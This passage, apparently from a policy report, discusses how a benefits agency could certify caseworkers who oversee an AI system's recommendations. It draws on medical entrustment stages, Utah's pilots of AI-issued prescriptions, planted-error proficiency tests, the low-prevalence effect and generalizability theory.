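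A small group should decide each move after reading all the evidence, without a formula that adds up scores. Ten Cate and Taylor have seen several programmes harm both learning and the final decisions by using such a "calculation of competence". They also encourage trainees to request promotion when they feel ready. A caseworker should have the same right, and if the group refuses her request, it should tell her which evidence is missing. If the evidence is insufficient, she stays at her current stage, however long she has been there.

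### Where the medical comparison breaks down

A surgeon supervising a gallbladder removal can usually tell whether the trainee is doing it properly, but the benefits agency may have nobody who can judge a trainee overseer's work as reliably. Its most senior caseworkers have no more experience of a new system than the trainees do, and the same persuasive summary can mislead them. Abdulnour and colleagues write that AI output can leave even experienced clinicians uncertain, and they cite a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed wrong answers from a language model. They also point out that doctors have always faced unfamiliar problems. Medical supervisors don't always know the right answer either, but they have at least treated many similar patients and seen what became of them.

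The scheme establishes the right decisions before testing anyone. Three disability specialists decide each test file from the documents alone, without seeing the system's output. If they disagree, the scheme removes the file from the scored test and uses it for discussion, where the best response may be to refer it. This makes the test somewhat easier than the job, which includes disputed claims. The first assessors must pass the test themselves, on files they did not help to prepare. The activity description excludes predictions about a claimant's future health because no such panel could settle them.

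Hospitals can learn a lot by watching trainee surgeons because every operation requires skill, but most of a caseworker's files require her only to accept a correct recommendation. If 2% of recommendations are wrong, an assessor who watches her handle 20 files has a 67% chance of seeing no wrong recommendation. Even 300 countersigned files would contain only about six, so a high rate of agreement with the senior is weak evidence of her ability to catch errors. Observation can still show whether she reads the evidence, explains her reasons and asks for help. The scheme tests error detection with planted errors before she enters stage 3 and again before stage 4.

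Software also changes faster than human anatomy. A caseworker may learn to catch one version's mistakes just before the provider replaces it. A change in the agency's own paperwork, such as a redesigned claim form, can have the same effect even if the provider has not changed the system. *From Agents to Governance* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example in which a hospital changes the template for its clinical notes, and an AI system that summarises them falls below its required accuracy of 95%. The director returns to an earlier version while the technical team repairs the new one.

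Under the scheme, the agency first runs a new version in the background on incoming claims while caseworkers continue to use the old one. Specialists look for the new version's errors and build a short test from them. Assessors take this test before the new version goes live, and other caseworkers drop one stage until they pass it. None of them repeats the tests on law and medicine. This works for two or three significant changes a year. If the provider changed the system every fortnight, the agency would either be testing constantly or have overseers authorised for a version no longer in use. It would have to negotiate fewer updates or continuously review a sample of everyone's decisions.

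Practice helps an overseer less reliably than it helps a surgeon. In medicine, authorisation usually expires when someone stops doing an activity, although Ten Cate and Taylor note that prolonged routine can also erode skill. An overseer is especially at risk of this because months of correct recommendations reward her for checking less. Part 8 of the description therefore requires a new test after 12 months of daily work. Cao and colleagues recommend training exercises with the AI switched off, so that clinicians can still find errors and take over when it fails. The caseworker could likewise decide a few claims each month without a recommendation.

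Another difficulty is that at stage 4 the caseworker is the last person to look at a file before the claimant receives a decision. A doctor who works unsupervised still has nurses and pharmacists who may question her orders. The caseworker's authorisation has to exempt her decisions from a routine second check, or it would be a formality. But the agency can still check whether its safeguard works, so spot checks and planted errors continue, and the analyst looks for unusual patterns across all files.

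Some decisions should never reach stage 4. If a wrong refusal would immediately cut off a claimant's only income, the agency might permanently require two people to decide each case separately. It would then have to acknowledge that it cannot entrust this work to one person, and pay for the second reader.

### Competence tiers for clinicians

Cao and colleagues propose a framework that at first looks similar, with three tiers of AI skills for clinicians. All clinical staff need the first tier, which includes checking AI output, protecting patient data and telling patients when AI is involved. The second tier is for "superusers", who evaluate whole systems and look for differences in performance between groups of patients. The third is for clinical leaders who set policy and supervise changes to the systems.

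Its main strength is turning competences into actions an assessor can observe. A first-tier clinician detects and corrects an invented reference or dosage by comparing the AI's draft with laboratory data and trusted guidelines. She also stops an AI agent that requests information it doesn't need, such as a patient's social history for a repeat prescription. A superuser works out whether a diagnostic tool misses too many sick people in a particular population. These are much better than awareness statements, and the benefits agency could adapt them.

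But the tiers describe jobs, so they don't determine when someone may do a job unsupervised. A nurse can spend her whole career in the first tier. In the benefits agency, the caseworker would need first-tier skills, the analyst second-tier skills and the head of the service third-tier skills. Each job would need its own activity description and its own route from observing to working alone, so that an excellent caseworker doesn't have to learn to draft liability policies before being trusted with claims.

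Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their framework still needs a trial across several institutions, and that good results in a skills examination would not guarantee fewer harmed patients. They also want employers to provide protected time for the advanced training. All of this applies equally to the five-stage scheme, which has even less evidence to support it.

### Staging trust in the AI system

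Other educators have applied entrustment to the AI. In *Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), Gin, O'Sullivan and colleagues ask which tasks a medical school can safely give to an AI tool, such as screening applications or appraising the quality of feedback. They judge a tool's ability (accuracy at the task), integrity (transparency and honesty) and benevolence (alignment with ethical principles), and propose an entrustment scale designed for AI. *SCALES-AI* rates AI tools for teaching emergency medicine, and expressly does not rate trainees or teachers. *Generative Language Models in Medical Education* applies the progression from observation to independent practice to AI systems, because a tool may be suitable for one task and unsafe for another.

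The benefits agency has to decide which claims the system may handle before it decides who may oversee them. It risks justifying each decision by the other, trusting the system because a caseworker checks it and the caseworker because the system is rarely wrong. To avoid this, the agency can measure the system's errors on files that specialists decide without it, and test the caseworker on files where the system is known to be wrong. It should also avoid relaxing both sets of checks in the same month, since a rise in wrong decisions would then be harder to notice and explain.

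A pilot in Utah reduces physician review of an AI system in stages. Nolla Health began the one-year pilot on 5 October 2026. Its system issues new prescriptions for mild to moderate acne, choosing only from approved topical treatments. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the next stage, with 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, each day. After that, physicians review a weekly sample. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla Health's medical adviser says the company tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand.

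The state's own account puts more weight on performance. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, pilots advance "on evidence, not on schedule". The review intervals it gives also differ from those in the press. The table compares the office's rules for Nolla with its rules for Legion, a company whose AI renews existing psychiatric prescriptions.

| Pilot | Review before the prescription goes out | Review afterwards | Long-term checks |
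|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla, new acne prescriptions | Two independent physicians approve each one. To advance, the system needs at least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops", such as pregnancy or severe acne. | Weekly | Monthly samples of at least 10% |
| Legion, psychiatric renewals | A physician reviews the first 250 requests. Agreement must exceed 98%. | The next 1,000 requests. Agreement must exceed 99%. | Monthly random samples |

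Several of Utah's rules would suit caseworkers. A severe adverse event returns the AI to full human review, and a missed benchmark stops its advance. The office counts a referral to a human as the system working correctly, and it writes agreements so that companies gain nothing by referring fewer patients. A benefits agency should likewise ensure that caseworkers gain nothing by referring fewer files. Utah also changed its agreement with Doctronic, another company that renews prescriptions. Doctronic's system originally advanced after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medicines needs its own 250. The same reasoning supports advancing caseworkers separately for renewals and first claims, because 250 good decisions on renewals are weak evidence that a caseworker can handle first claims.

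The Utah pilots and the five-stage scheme relax different checks. In Utah, physicians review fewer of an AI system's prescriptions as trust in it grows, although each prescription is still issued under a physician's licence. Under the five-stage scheme, the caseworker reads every file at every stage, but her work is checked less as the stages progress. Utah's thresholds measure the AI against the physicians, so they are reliable only to the extent that the physicians pay attention.

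Suppose the acne system chose the wrong treatment for ten of its first 100 patients. Agreement would be 90% if the physicians noticed all ten errors, too low for the system to advance, but 96% if they noticed only four, which would clear the 95% threshold. The system could therefore gain autonomy sooner if the physicians were less careful. Having two reviewers reduces this risk, particularly if each chooses a treatment before seeing the system's choice. Utah also has independent auditors examine decision logs and stress-test the system's safeguards.

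Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic's system recommended renewal in 72% of cases during its first five months, and that reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The sample was small and the reviewers were the company's own physicians, so the state has begun an independent review. The 91% agreement rate doesn't show whether the physicians caught all of the system's mistakes or only some. Utah could find out by placing a few deliberately wrong prescriptions among those awaiting approval and counting how many the physicians stop.

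## Testing overseers with planted errors

The five-stage scheme requires a caseworker to pass two planted-error tests, one before she issues decisions herself and another before she works alone. The agency would have to write those tests, choose their length and set a pass mark. It can learn from three older schemes for people who look for rare faults in large numbers of images.

### Three schemes already in use

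Airports test security officers during live work with threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and records whether the officer notices it. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that officers would otherwise get almost no feedback, because real threats are so rare. At many airports, under EU rules, an officer whose hit rate falls below a minimum must take remedial training and pass an image test before returning to work.

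The US federal regulation *Proficiency Testing by Specialty and Subspecialty* (eCFR) requires everyone who examines cervical smears for signs of cancer to take an individual test each year. Each person has two hours to classify ten glass slides and needs a score of 90% to pass. Someone who fails takes another ten-slide test within 45 days. After a second failure, the laboratory must retrain them and re-examine every smear they read until they pass a 20-slide test. If they fail that test, they must stop examining smears immediately and can resume only after completing at least 35 hours of further education and passing another 20-slide test.

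The UK requires everyone who reads screening mammograms to take part in a scheme called PERFORMS. Twice a year, the scheme offers a set of 60 cases, with challenging cancers among normal and benign cases (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023, *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening*). Getting the same information from ordinary work would take too long because cancers are rare. *Look how far we have come*, an article on training mammogram readers, reports about 8 to 15 cancers per 1,000 women screened in rich countries, so an audit can need several years to classify one reader.

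### Building the test files

The most useful planted errors are mistakes that the benefits system has made. The agency could find some in its appeal records, but those records would include almost no wrong awards, because people hardly ever appeal against awards they should not have received. Specialists could also decide a random sample of claims without the system, which would reveal wrong awards too, but they would have to decide about 1,000 claims to find 20 errors. The agency can get more planted errors by making variants of real ones, such as the same omitted letter in a claim for a different illness. Inventing errors from scratch is riskier because the system may never make those mistakes.

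The files should cover each known way the system fails, and include both wrong refusals and wrong awards. Within each type, some errors should be harder to spot than others. In one file the system might contradict the first page of the medical report, and in another the decisive fact might be a single sentence on page nine.

As the staged scheme requires, three specialists then determine the correct decision from the documents alone. For the US smear test, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Cytology; gynecologic examinations* similarly requires at least three certified pathologists to agree unanimously on every slide, and a tissue biopsy to confirm any cancer or precancerous change.

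Birdsong, Howell and colleagues (2006) argue in *Scientific issues related to the cytology proficiency testing regulations* that expert agreement alone does not make a test fair. They wrote for a consortium of professional bodies whose members had to take the smear-reading proficiency test, so they had an interest in easing it, but they support this point with data. In a workshop they cite, 92% and 94% of examinees gave the official answer for two slides showing a low-grade abnormality. Only 66.7% did so for a third slide with the same official answer, so anyone given that slide took a harder test.

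Birdsong and colleagues want test makers to try out every slide on practising readers before using it in a test. They describe a programme that keeps a slide only if at least 20 people have answered, at least 90% of them are right, and the standard error of that percentage is no more than five percentage points. With 20 answers, at least 19 must be right. Among slides that experts had already agreed were high-grade (severely abnormal or cancerous), 9% of conventional smears and 17.6% of those made with a newer liquid-based method failed this trial.

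A benefits agency should copy the trial run but be careful with the 90% rule, which would remove the errors that most caseworkers miss. Those may be the ones that harm the most claimants. When too few caseworkers get a file right in the trial, the agency can show them the decisive document and ask them again. If they now agree with the panel, the answer is sound and the error is just hard to spot, so the file can stay in the test. If they still disagree, the file is better used for discussion than in a scored test. Anyone who tries out a file cannot later be tested on it, so a small agency would need to borrow people from another office for the trial.

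The test mixes the planted errors with correct recommendations, including some that look odd, to show whether an overseer overrides too often. Threat image projection lacks this check if an airport looks only at the hit rate, because an officer who stopped every bag would catch every planted gun. The assessor records misses, false overrides and the type of each planted error.

### How many errors a test needs

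Suppose the agency wants 95% confidence that a caseworker catches at least 90% of wrong recommendations. It then needs a test that someone who catches only 90% would pass at most 5% of the time. If each catch is independent, such a person catches all of *n* planted errors with probability 0.9ⁿ. That is 5.2% for 28 errors and 4.7% for 29, so the shortest test has 29 errors and allows no misses.

Allowing one miss makes the test longer. The probability of at most one miss in 46 errors is

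0.9⁴⁶ + 46 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁵ ≈ 4.8%

and with 45 errors it would still be above 5%. The table gives the chance of passing for caseworkers with different true catch rates.

| Planted errors | Misses allowed | Catches 90% | Catches 95% | Catches 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 4.7% | 23% | 56% |
| 46 | 1 | 4.8% | 32% | 77% |
| 61 | 2 | 4.9% | 41% | 88% |
| 180 | 11 | 4.6% | 81% | Over 99% |

The short tests keep out nearly everyone at the 90% borderline, but they also fail most of the people the agency wants. If 100 caseworkers who each catch 95% of errors took the 29-error test, about 77 would fail. The test would need about 180 errors for four in five of them to pass.

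Retests give good caseworkers more chances to pass, but they also weaken the guarantee. With three attempts at different 29-error tests, a caseworker who catches 95% of errors has a 54% chance of passing at least once. The chance for one who catches only 90% also rises, from 4.7% to 13%. An agency that allows retests should add up the results of all attempts or make each new test longer.

The calculation treats every error as an independent trial, which is too optimistic if a caseworker consistently misses one kind of error. Someone who never reads handwritten letters will miss all ten errors that depend on them, and those ten misses reveal one fault. Results for each type of error are therefore more useful for retraining than the total.

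The same arithmetic applies to false overrides. A caseworker who reviews 29 correct files and overrides none has shown, with 95% confidence, that she overrides fewer than 10% of correct recommendations. But at a rate just under 10%, she would still make far more false overrides than the system makes errors. To show a rate below 2%, she would have to review 149 correct files and override none.

An agency can wait for natural errors, but this takes a lot of work. At an error rate of 2%, a caseworker has to review about 1,450 claims to encounter 29 errors. At four minutes per claim, this takes 14 working days, and somebody else working at the same speed has to spend 97 hours deciding all the claims again to find out which recommendations were wrong. For 180 errors, one caseworker would need 9,000 reviews and 600 hours of second reading. Once the agency has a set of planted errors with known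 answers, it can reuse them to test many caseworkers.

By this measure the US smear test is very short. A ten-slide set must include at least one high-grade slide. If it has only one, a reader who misses one in five such slides has an 80% chance of classifying that slide correctly.

### Setting the pass mark

The 90% in these calculations is an assumption, and the agency needs a reason for whatever figure it chooses. It could start from the harm it is prepared to accept. If the system makes 20 errors in 1,000 recommendations, a caseworker who catches 90% lets two wrong decisions through, and one who catches 80% lets four through.

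*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates AI-guided review in the US food benefit programme. It assumes that AI flags 80% of detectable errors and that human reviewers correct 80% of the real errors among the flags. When the researchers lowered the reviewers' rate to 60%, review guided by AI alone brought 17 jurisdictions to the target. The number was the same when they instead lowered the AI's detection rate to 60%. In this model, weaker reviewers therefore reduced the benefit about as much as a weaker AI system did. A planted-error test could replace the assumed 80% for reviewers with a measurement.

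A pass mark can also be based on what experts expect of a competent person. In the Angoff method, a common way of doing this, each member of an expert panel imagines a caseworker who is only just good enough to do the job and estimates her chance of judging each file correctly. The organisers average the estimates for each file and add up the averages to get the pass mark.

Suppose a test has 40 planted errors, ten of each of four types. The panel estimates that the borderline caseworker has a 95% chance of noticing an omitted letter, 90% for a misread date, 80% for a misapplied legal rule and 70% for a confusion between two similar illnesses. Her expected score is 9.5 + 9 + 8 + 7 = 33.5 out of 40, or 84%. The panel does the same for the correct files to set a limit on false overrides. Experts who already know the answer easily underestimate how hard a file is, so they should see the results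 of the trial run and revise their estimates.

The Angoff figure is the borderline caseworker's average score, so she would pass about half the time if the pass mark were set there. An agency that considers it worse to authorise a weak overseer than to retest a good one should set the mark higher. The panel's figure may also fall short of what claimants need. If the agency's leadership has decided on 90% and the panel expects only 84%, the agency should change the working conditions rather than lower the pass mark.

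The agency also has to decide how much worse a miss is than a false override. The smear test does this with points. A correct answer earns ten points, and calling a high-grade slide normal loses five points, so a reader who makes only that mistake on a ten-slide test scores 85 and fails. A pathologist whose only mistake is calling a normal slide high-grade gets zero for that slide, scores 90 and passes. A cytotechnologist, the technician who usually reads the smear before the pathologist, gets five points for the same false alarm. The lighter penalty makes sense when someone else will look at the slide before the patient is treated. It also makes sense for a false override that only sends a benefits file to a colleague.

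Birdsong and colleagues see no justification for punishing a miss more than a false alarm, and propose zero points for both. The pathologist who missed one high-grade slide would then score 90 and pass. That seems hard to defend for a cancer test, because a missed lesion can go untreated. But they have a point that the regulation should give reasons for its weights.

A heavy penalty could lead readers to call every doubtful slide abnormal. *False-Positive Papanicolaou (PAP) Test Rates in the College of American Pathologists* (Crothers, Booth and colleagues, 2014) looked for this effect in 420,079 answers to negative slides. It compared 2000 to 2005, when the programme was educational, with 2006 to 2011, when participants had to pass the test to keep practising. The share of negative slides that pathologists called high-grade fell from 1.2% to 0.8%, and the cytotechnologists' rate hardly changed.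 For slides with no infection or other benign change to explain a mistake, however, false alarms rose from 1.0% to 1.4%. If the penalty made readers more defensive, the effect was small and limited to some kinds of slide.

Test content can also raise readers' threshold for recalling women. Because unnecessary recalls were increasing, PERFORMS offered an optional set of mammograms in 2021 with features that do not need further investigation. Chen and colleagues studied the 317 readers who took this set as well as the regular sets before and after it. These readers recalled significantly fewer women in the later regular set than in the earlier one. They had volunteered for the optional set, so other readers might not respond in the same way.

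For the caseworker, separate limits on missed errors and false overrides are safer than one combined score. Suppose she takes a test with 30 wrong and 30 correct recommendations, misses three errors and makes three false overrides. Both rates are 10%, but in 1,000 live files with 20 wrong recommendations, they would produce two misses and 98 false overrides. An assessor should convert test results into expected numbers at the real error rate before anyone judges whether they are acceptable.

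### When errors are rare

Even that conversion assumes that a caseworker is as alert at work as in the test. People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people in the 2005 experiment missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

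Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before they reported one, but their sensitivity, d′, did not change reliably. The average shift in threshold was large, at 1.8 standard deviations, and the study found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists.

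This is why a test in which half the items are wrong overstates how many errors a candidate will catch at work. In Wolfe's experiment, the share of targets found fell from 93% to 70%, which corresponds to a threshold about 0.95 standard deviations higher if sensitivity stayed the same. Suppose a caseworker catches 90% of errors in a balanced test and wrongly overrides 10% of correct items. If her threshold rose by the same amount at work, she would catch only about 63% of errors. She would also wrongly override only about 1% of correct items, so the balanced test would overstate her false overrides too.

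The true drop for benefits caseworkers could be smaller. The experiments used images, and most had people search for simple shapes, objects or simulated baggage. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, which may mean journals published the more striking results. The shift was also larger when participants learned after every trial whether they had been right, since most of that feedback confirmed there had been nothing to find. Caseworkers seldom learn whether a decision was right. In some experiments where people sorted items into categories without feedback, they even became more willing to report the rare category.

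Psychologists also disagree about the cause. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute misses of the rarer targets mainly to wandering attention. If they are right, shorter sessions or more varied work might help caseworkers more than advice to be suspicious.

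A test in which errors are as rare as they are at work would solve this problem, but it would be impractically long. At four minutes a file, a test with 29 errors among 58 files takes just under four hours. With the same number of errors, it would take 19 hours if one file in ten were wrong, and 97 hours at the real rate of 2%. A test with errors in half the files is still useful for finding out whether a caseworker can recognise an error at all, provided the agency treats her catch rate as an upper estimate.

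### Planting errors in live work

Planting errors among a caseworker's ordinary files solves much of this problem. Two planted files a day would take her eight minutes and raise the share of wrong recommendations from 2% to about 4%. After 90 working days she would have faced 180 planted errors, enough for the longest test in the table. Those 90 days fit within the roughly five months that the staged scheme allows between checking a sample of her work and letting her decide alone.

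The first test should remain a separate simulation so that everyone can judge the same files with ample time. No claimant is at risk, so a caseworker whose ability is still unknown can take it. The second test, in the normal queue, shows what she does on a busy day when she does not know which file is the test.

Live planting has a danger of its own, since a wrong recommendation that the caseworker accepts could reach a real person. An agency needs at least these safeguards:

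- The planted file is an altered copy of a closed claim, with an invented name and reference number. Nobody plants a wrong recommendation on an open claim.
- A hidden marker stops the software from sending letters, changing payments or updating a claimant's record. A second person checks every day that the marker has blocked all the planted files and no real ones, because a real decision blocked by mistake could leave someone without money.
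- If the caseworker asks for more medical evidence, her request goes to the test coordinator and not to a doctor.
- The agency removes planted files from its official statistics and from any data used to retrain the system.
- The minutes spent on planted files count as working time, so that the test doesn't make her rush real claims.

The copies still contain medical information, so the agency must remove identifying details and clear the practice with its data protection officer. It should also tell caseworkers that it plants errors, but not when.

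Planted errors may help people find real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among similar shapes. A T appeared in 10% of the 250 ordinary trials, which gave no feedback. Adding 50 trials that always contained a T, and pointing it out after each answer, raised the share of Ts the students found in the ordinary trials. Scattering the extra trials worked as well as presenting them in a block that mixed trials with and without a T.

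The benefit depended on how closely the planted targets resembled the ones people had to find. When students had to look for both T and O, the extra trials mainly helped with whichever letter appeared in them more often. If every planted error in the benefits office were an omitted handwritten letter, caseworkers might get better at noticing those but no better at noticing a misapplied rule. The study also planted far more trials than an agency could manage, since one trial in six was planted and a quarter of all trials contained a target. Planting two files a day may be enough to measure performance but not to improve it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases into a screening task did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen.

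The experiments suggest that the agency should tell a caseworker about each planted error soon after she decides the file, and show her the evidence if she missed it. It should not send a "correct" message after every ordinary acceptance, because that would keep reminding her how rarely anything is wrong.

Planted files also have to look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 airport officers to rate 600 projected images. After adjusting for how they had chosen the images, they found that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic situation. Some guns appeared to pass through another object, and others lay where no attacker would hide them. Officers who learn to spot such flaws can score well without looking for threats. In a benefits file, the equivalent might be a medical report dated after the decision or an address that doesn't exist.

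### Whether test scores predict performance at work

The best evidence on whether test scores match real performance comes from breast screening, because the English programme records what each reader finds. Chen and James (2020), in *The Relationship between Mammography Readers' Real-Life Performance and Performance in a Test*, compared those records with scores on the PERFORMS test. Detection rates, recall rates and the share of recalled women who had cancer all correlated positively with the matching test measures. Readers who were outliers on the test found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 7.9 for the others. The study covered 452 readers over about three years, according to James and Cornford's abstract of it.

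The difference of seven cancers in every 10,000 women is worth knowing about, but it is between group averages, so it does not show how often the test would misjudge an individual. *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data?*, an earlier analysis by the same research group (Chen, James and colleagues, 2019), reported a similar result. Among 447 readers, those who found many cancers at work had higher test scores than those who both found few and recalled many healthy women.

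A smaller study is harder to interpret. *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* compared 41 readers' test results with changes in their detection rates at work around the year they first took a test set. Detection rates rose more for readers who caught more cancers in the test (a correlation of 0.69), but also for readers who raised more false alarms in it. A low threshold for flagging a case could produce both results, even if readers got no better at telling cancers from healthy tissue.

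Test conditions can raise scores as well. *Test set mammography data can reasonably describe actual clinical reporting* summarises a comparison that found reasonable agreement between test and clinical reporting but warned of inflated sensitivity in the test. *Assessing reader performance in radiology, an imperfect science* gives four reasons why the two may differ: in a test, readers know someone is checking them, the surroundings are artificial, the answers are simpler than real reports, and abnormal cases are more common.

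The evidence is much weaker for the smear test. *Final 2005 National Cytology Proficiency Testing Results* reports that 91% of 12,831 people passed on their first attempt in the first national round, compared with 67% of pathologists who worked without a cytotechnologist. By 2025, the pass rates were 97% overall and 84% for pathologists working without a cytotechnologist, according to *Cytology GYN Proficiency Testing Statistics* from CMS, the US agency that runs the scheme. The number of pathologists in that group fell from 468 to 183 over the same period.

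Readers may have improved, weaker ones may have left, or the slides may have become easier for competent people. The College of American Pathologists uses only slides that at least 90% of earlier participants answered correctly, which makes a high pass rate likely. In *Pap proficiency testing*, Crothers, Blond and Chmara (2014) think the test has discouraged some pathologists from reading smears on their own, and they found no solid evidence that it improves patient care. Cervical cancer rates fell slightly between 2006 and 2011, from 6.93 to 6.73 cases per 100,000 women, but they had been declining since 1975, and better smear technology and tests for the virus that causes the disease could explain the change.

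Airports can hardly check their scheme this way. Riz à Porta and colleagues found an average hit rate of 88% at the airport they studied, but real bombs are too rare for anyone to compare an officer's score with the number of real bombs she finds.

A benefits agency is in a better position than an airport, because 2% of its recommendations are wrong and specialists can establish which ones. The specialists could re-decide a random sample of live claims from caseworkers with high and low test scores, without knowing which group each caseworker is in. To compare the groups on 100 natural errors each, they would have to read about 10,000 files, which would take 667 hours at four minutes a file. Several agencies that use the same system could share the work.

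## How many observations and assessors a sound decision needs

The agency can plant errors to test whether a caseworker catches wrong recommendations. It relies on observation to assess the rest of her work, but a single rating may depend as much on the assessor or the file as on her performance. Researchers have analysed well over 100,000 ratings of trainee doctors and medical students to estimate how many ratings a sound decision needs.

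### Four tools for judging people at work

Workplace-based assessment means judging a person's performance by observing real work, usually with a short structured form. *The reliability of a portfolio of workplace-based assessments in anesthesia training* (Castanelli, Moonen-van Loon and colleagues, 2019) describes four tools that anaesthetists in Australia and New Zealand use. The last column of the table lists suggested counterparts for the benefits office.

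| Tool | What happens in a hospital | Counterpart for the caseworker |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-clinical evaluation exercise (mini-CEX) | A supervisor watches all or part of a real case | A senior watches her decide a live file |
| Direct observation of procedural skills | A supervisor watches one technical procedure | A senior watches her carry out the stop drill |
| Case-based discussion | The trainee presents a past case and justifies how she handled it | She explains a closed file, sometimes one where she accepted the recommendation |
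| Multi-source feedback | Surgeons, nurses and other colleagues rate her work over a period, and a supervisor turns their ratings into one result | The analyst, the appeals staff and other caseworkers comment on her reports and notes |

Each tool misses something. A case discussion tests reasoning, but a fluent caseworker could describe careful checks that she never made. Watching her would show whether she opened the consultant's letter, but not what she understood from it. Her case notes add evidence with little extra work, because she writes them anyway.

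### How generalizability theory separates the person from the rest

Suppose an assessor watches the caseworker on Monday and rates her 4 on a five-level scale of how independently she can work. On Thursday, another assessor rates her 2. The second assessor may be stricter with everyone, or only with her, perhaps out of dislike for her terse notes. Thursday's file may have been harder, or she may have slept badly. Only her lasting ability should affect her authorisation.

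Generalizability theory is a statistical method for estimating how much each of these influences contributes to the scores. Tavakol and Brennan (2013), in *Medical education assessment*, explain that the classical approach puts all error into a single term, whereas this method divides it among its sources, called facets. Assessors, tasks, settings and occasions can be facets. *Dependability of preservice clinical teaching scores using Generalizability Theory* applies the method outside medicine, to student teachers.

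The first step, a generalizability study, divides the variance of the scores, or how widely they spread around their average, among its sources. The study works best when each person has several assessors and each assessor rates several people. An assessor's low scores for everyone reflect a difference between assessors, while a low score only for one person whom others rate highly indicates an interaction between that assessor and that person. The remaining variance, called the residual, combines the peculiarities of the case and the day with chance.

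The second step, a decision study, predicts how dependable the average score would be with other numbers of assessors and observations. Averaging partly cancels errors, so with four assessors instead of one, the variance due to differences in their strictness falls to a quarter.

A decision study can produce two coefficients, both between 0 and 1. The generalizability coefficient measures how well the scores rank people, and the Phi coefficient measures how well they place people against a fixed standard. If every assessor in an office gives scores one level too low, the ranking is still right, but competent people fall below the pass mark. A benefits agency wants to authorise everyone who meets its standard, so it needs Phi:

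Phi = variance between people ÷ (variance between people + error variance)

Castanelli and colleagues accept a coefficient of 0.7 for interim decisions about a trainee and require 0.8 for final ones. Many researchers use these thresholds, but they are conventions. Nobody has shown that a hospital with a Phi of 0.8 makes safe decisions.

### What 45,526 observations in Taiwan show

The most detailed recent figures come from Taiwan's training scheme for ear, nose and throat specialists. Chen and colleagues analysed 45,526 observations of 466 residents (trainee specialists) by 448 assessors, made between August 2022 and May 2026. They divided the variance as follows.

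| Source of variance | Share | What it would mean in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Resident | 26.9% | Lasting differences between caseworkers |
| Assessor | 10.8% | Some assessors are stricter with everyone |
| Resident by assessor | 10.4% | An assessor is unusually strict or generous with one caseworker |
| Activity | 4.2% | Some case types earn lower ratings for everyone |
| Assessor by activity | 3.1% | An assessor is stricter about some case types |
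| Workplace setting | 2.5% | Ratings are lower in some offices |
| Resident by activity | 2.0% | A caseworker is better at some case types than others |
| Residual | 40.1% | The particular file, the day and chance |

With a single observation, Phi is therefore only 0.27. To see how it rises, take ten observations by three assessors, covering three activities in two settings. The two sources tied to residents' assessors shrink to (10.8 + 10.4) ÷ 3, or 7.1. The two tied to activities shrink to (4.2 + 2.0) ÷ 3, or 2.1. The setting contributes 2.5 ÷ 2, or 1.3, and the residual 40.1 ÷ 10, or 4.0. The assessor-by-activity term adds about 0.3. The error comes to about 14.7, which gives

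Phi = 26.9 ÷ (26.9 + 14.7) ≈ 0.65

Chen and colleagues calculated the same figure and several larger combinations.

| Observations | Assessors | Activities | Settings | Generalizability coefficient | Phi | Standard error, in levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| 30 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| 40 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.25 |
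| 60 | 9 | 10 | 5 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 10 | 11 | 5 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.21 |

The number of assessors sets a limit that more observations can't overcome. If one person makes every observation, the 10.8% and the 10.4% never shrink. Even with endless observations across every activity and setting, Phi could not exceed

26.9 ÷ (26.9 + 10.8 + 10.4) ≈ 0.56

By the same calculation, the limit is 0.72 with two assessors, 0.79 with three and 0.84 with four. On these figures, a manager who watched the caseworker every day for a year would have a weaker basis for a decision than three colleagues who had watched her ten times between them. Adding assessors also reduces the number of observations needed. With six activities and four settings, 30 observations by six assessors and 20 observations by eight both reached a Phi of 0.80.

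The last column of the table gives the standard error of measurement, the typical distance between a resident's average rating and the average she would get from unlimited observations. With 30 observations it is 0.28 of a level, so a 95% margin is about 0.55 either way. If her ratings averaged 3.6, her long-run average could plausibly be anywhere from 3.05 to 4.15. Even a Phi of 0.80 is not enough to tell whether she is closer to level 3 (working with a supervisor nearby) or level 4 (working unsupervised). The calculation also treats the levels as equally spaced, which Touchie disputes.

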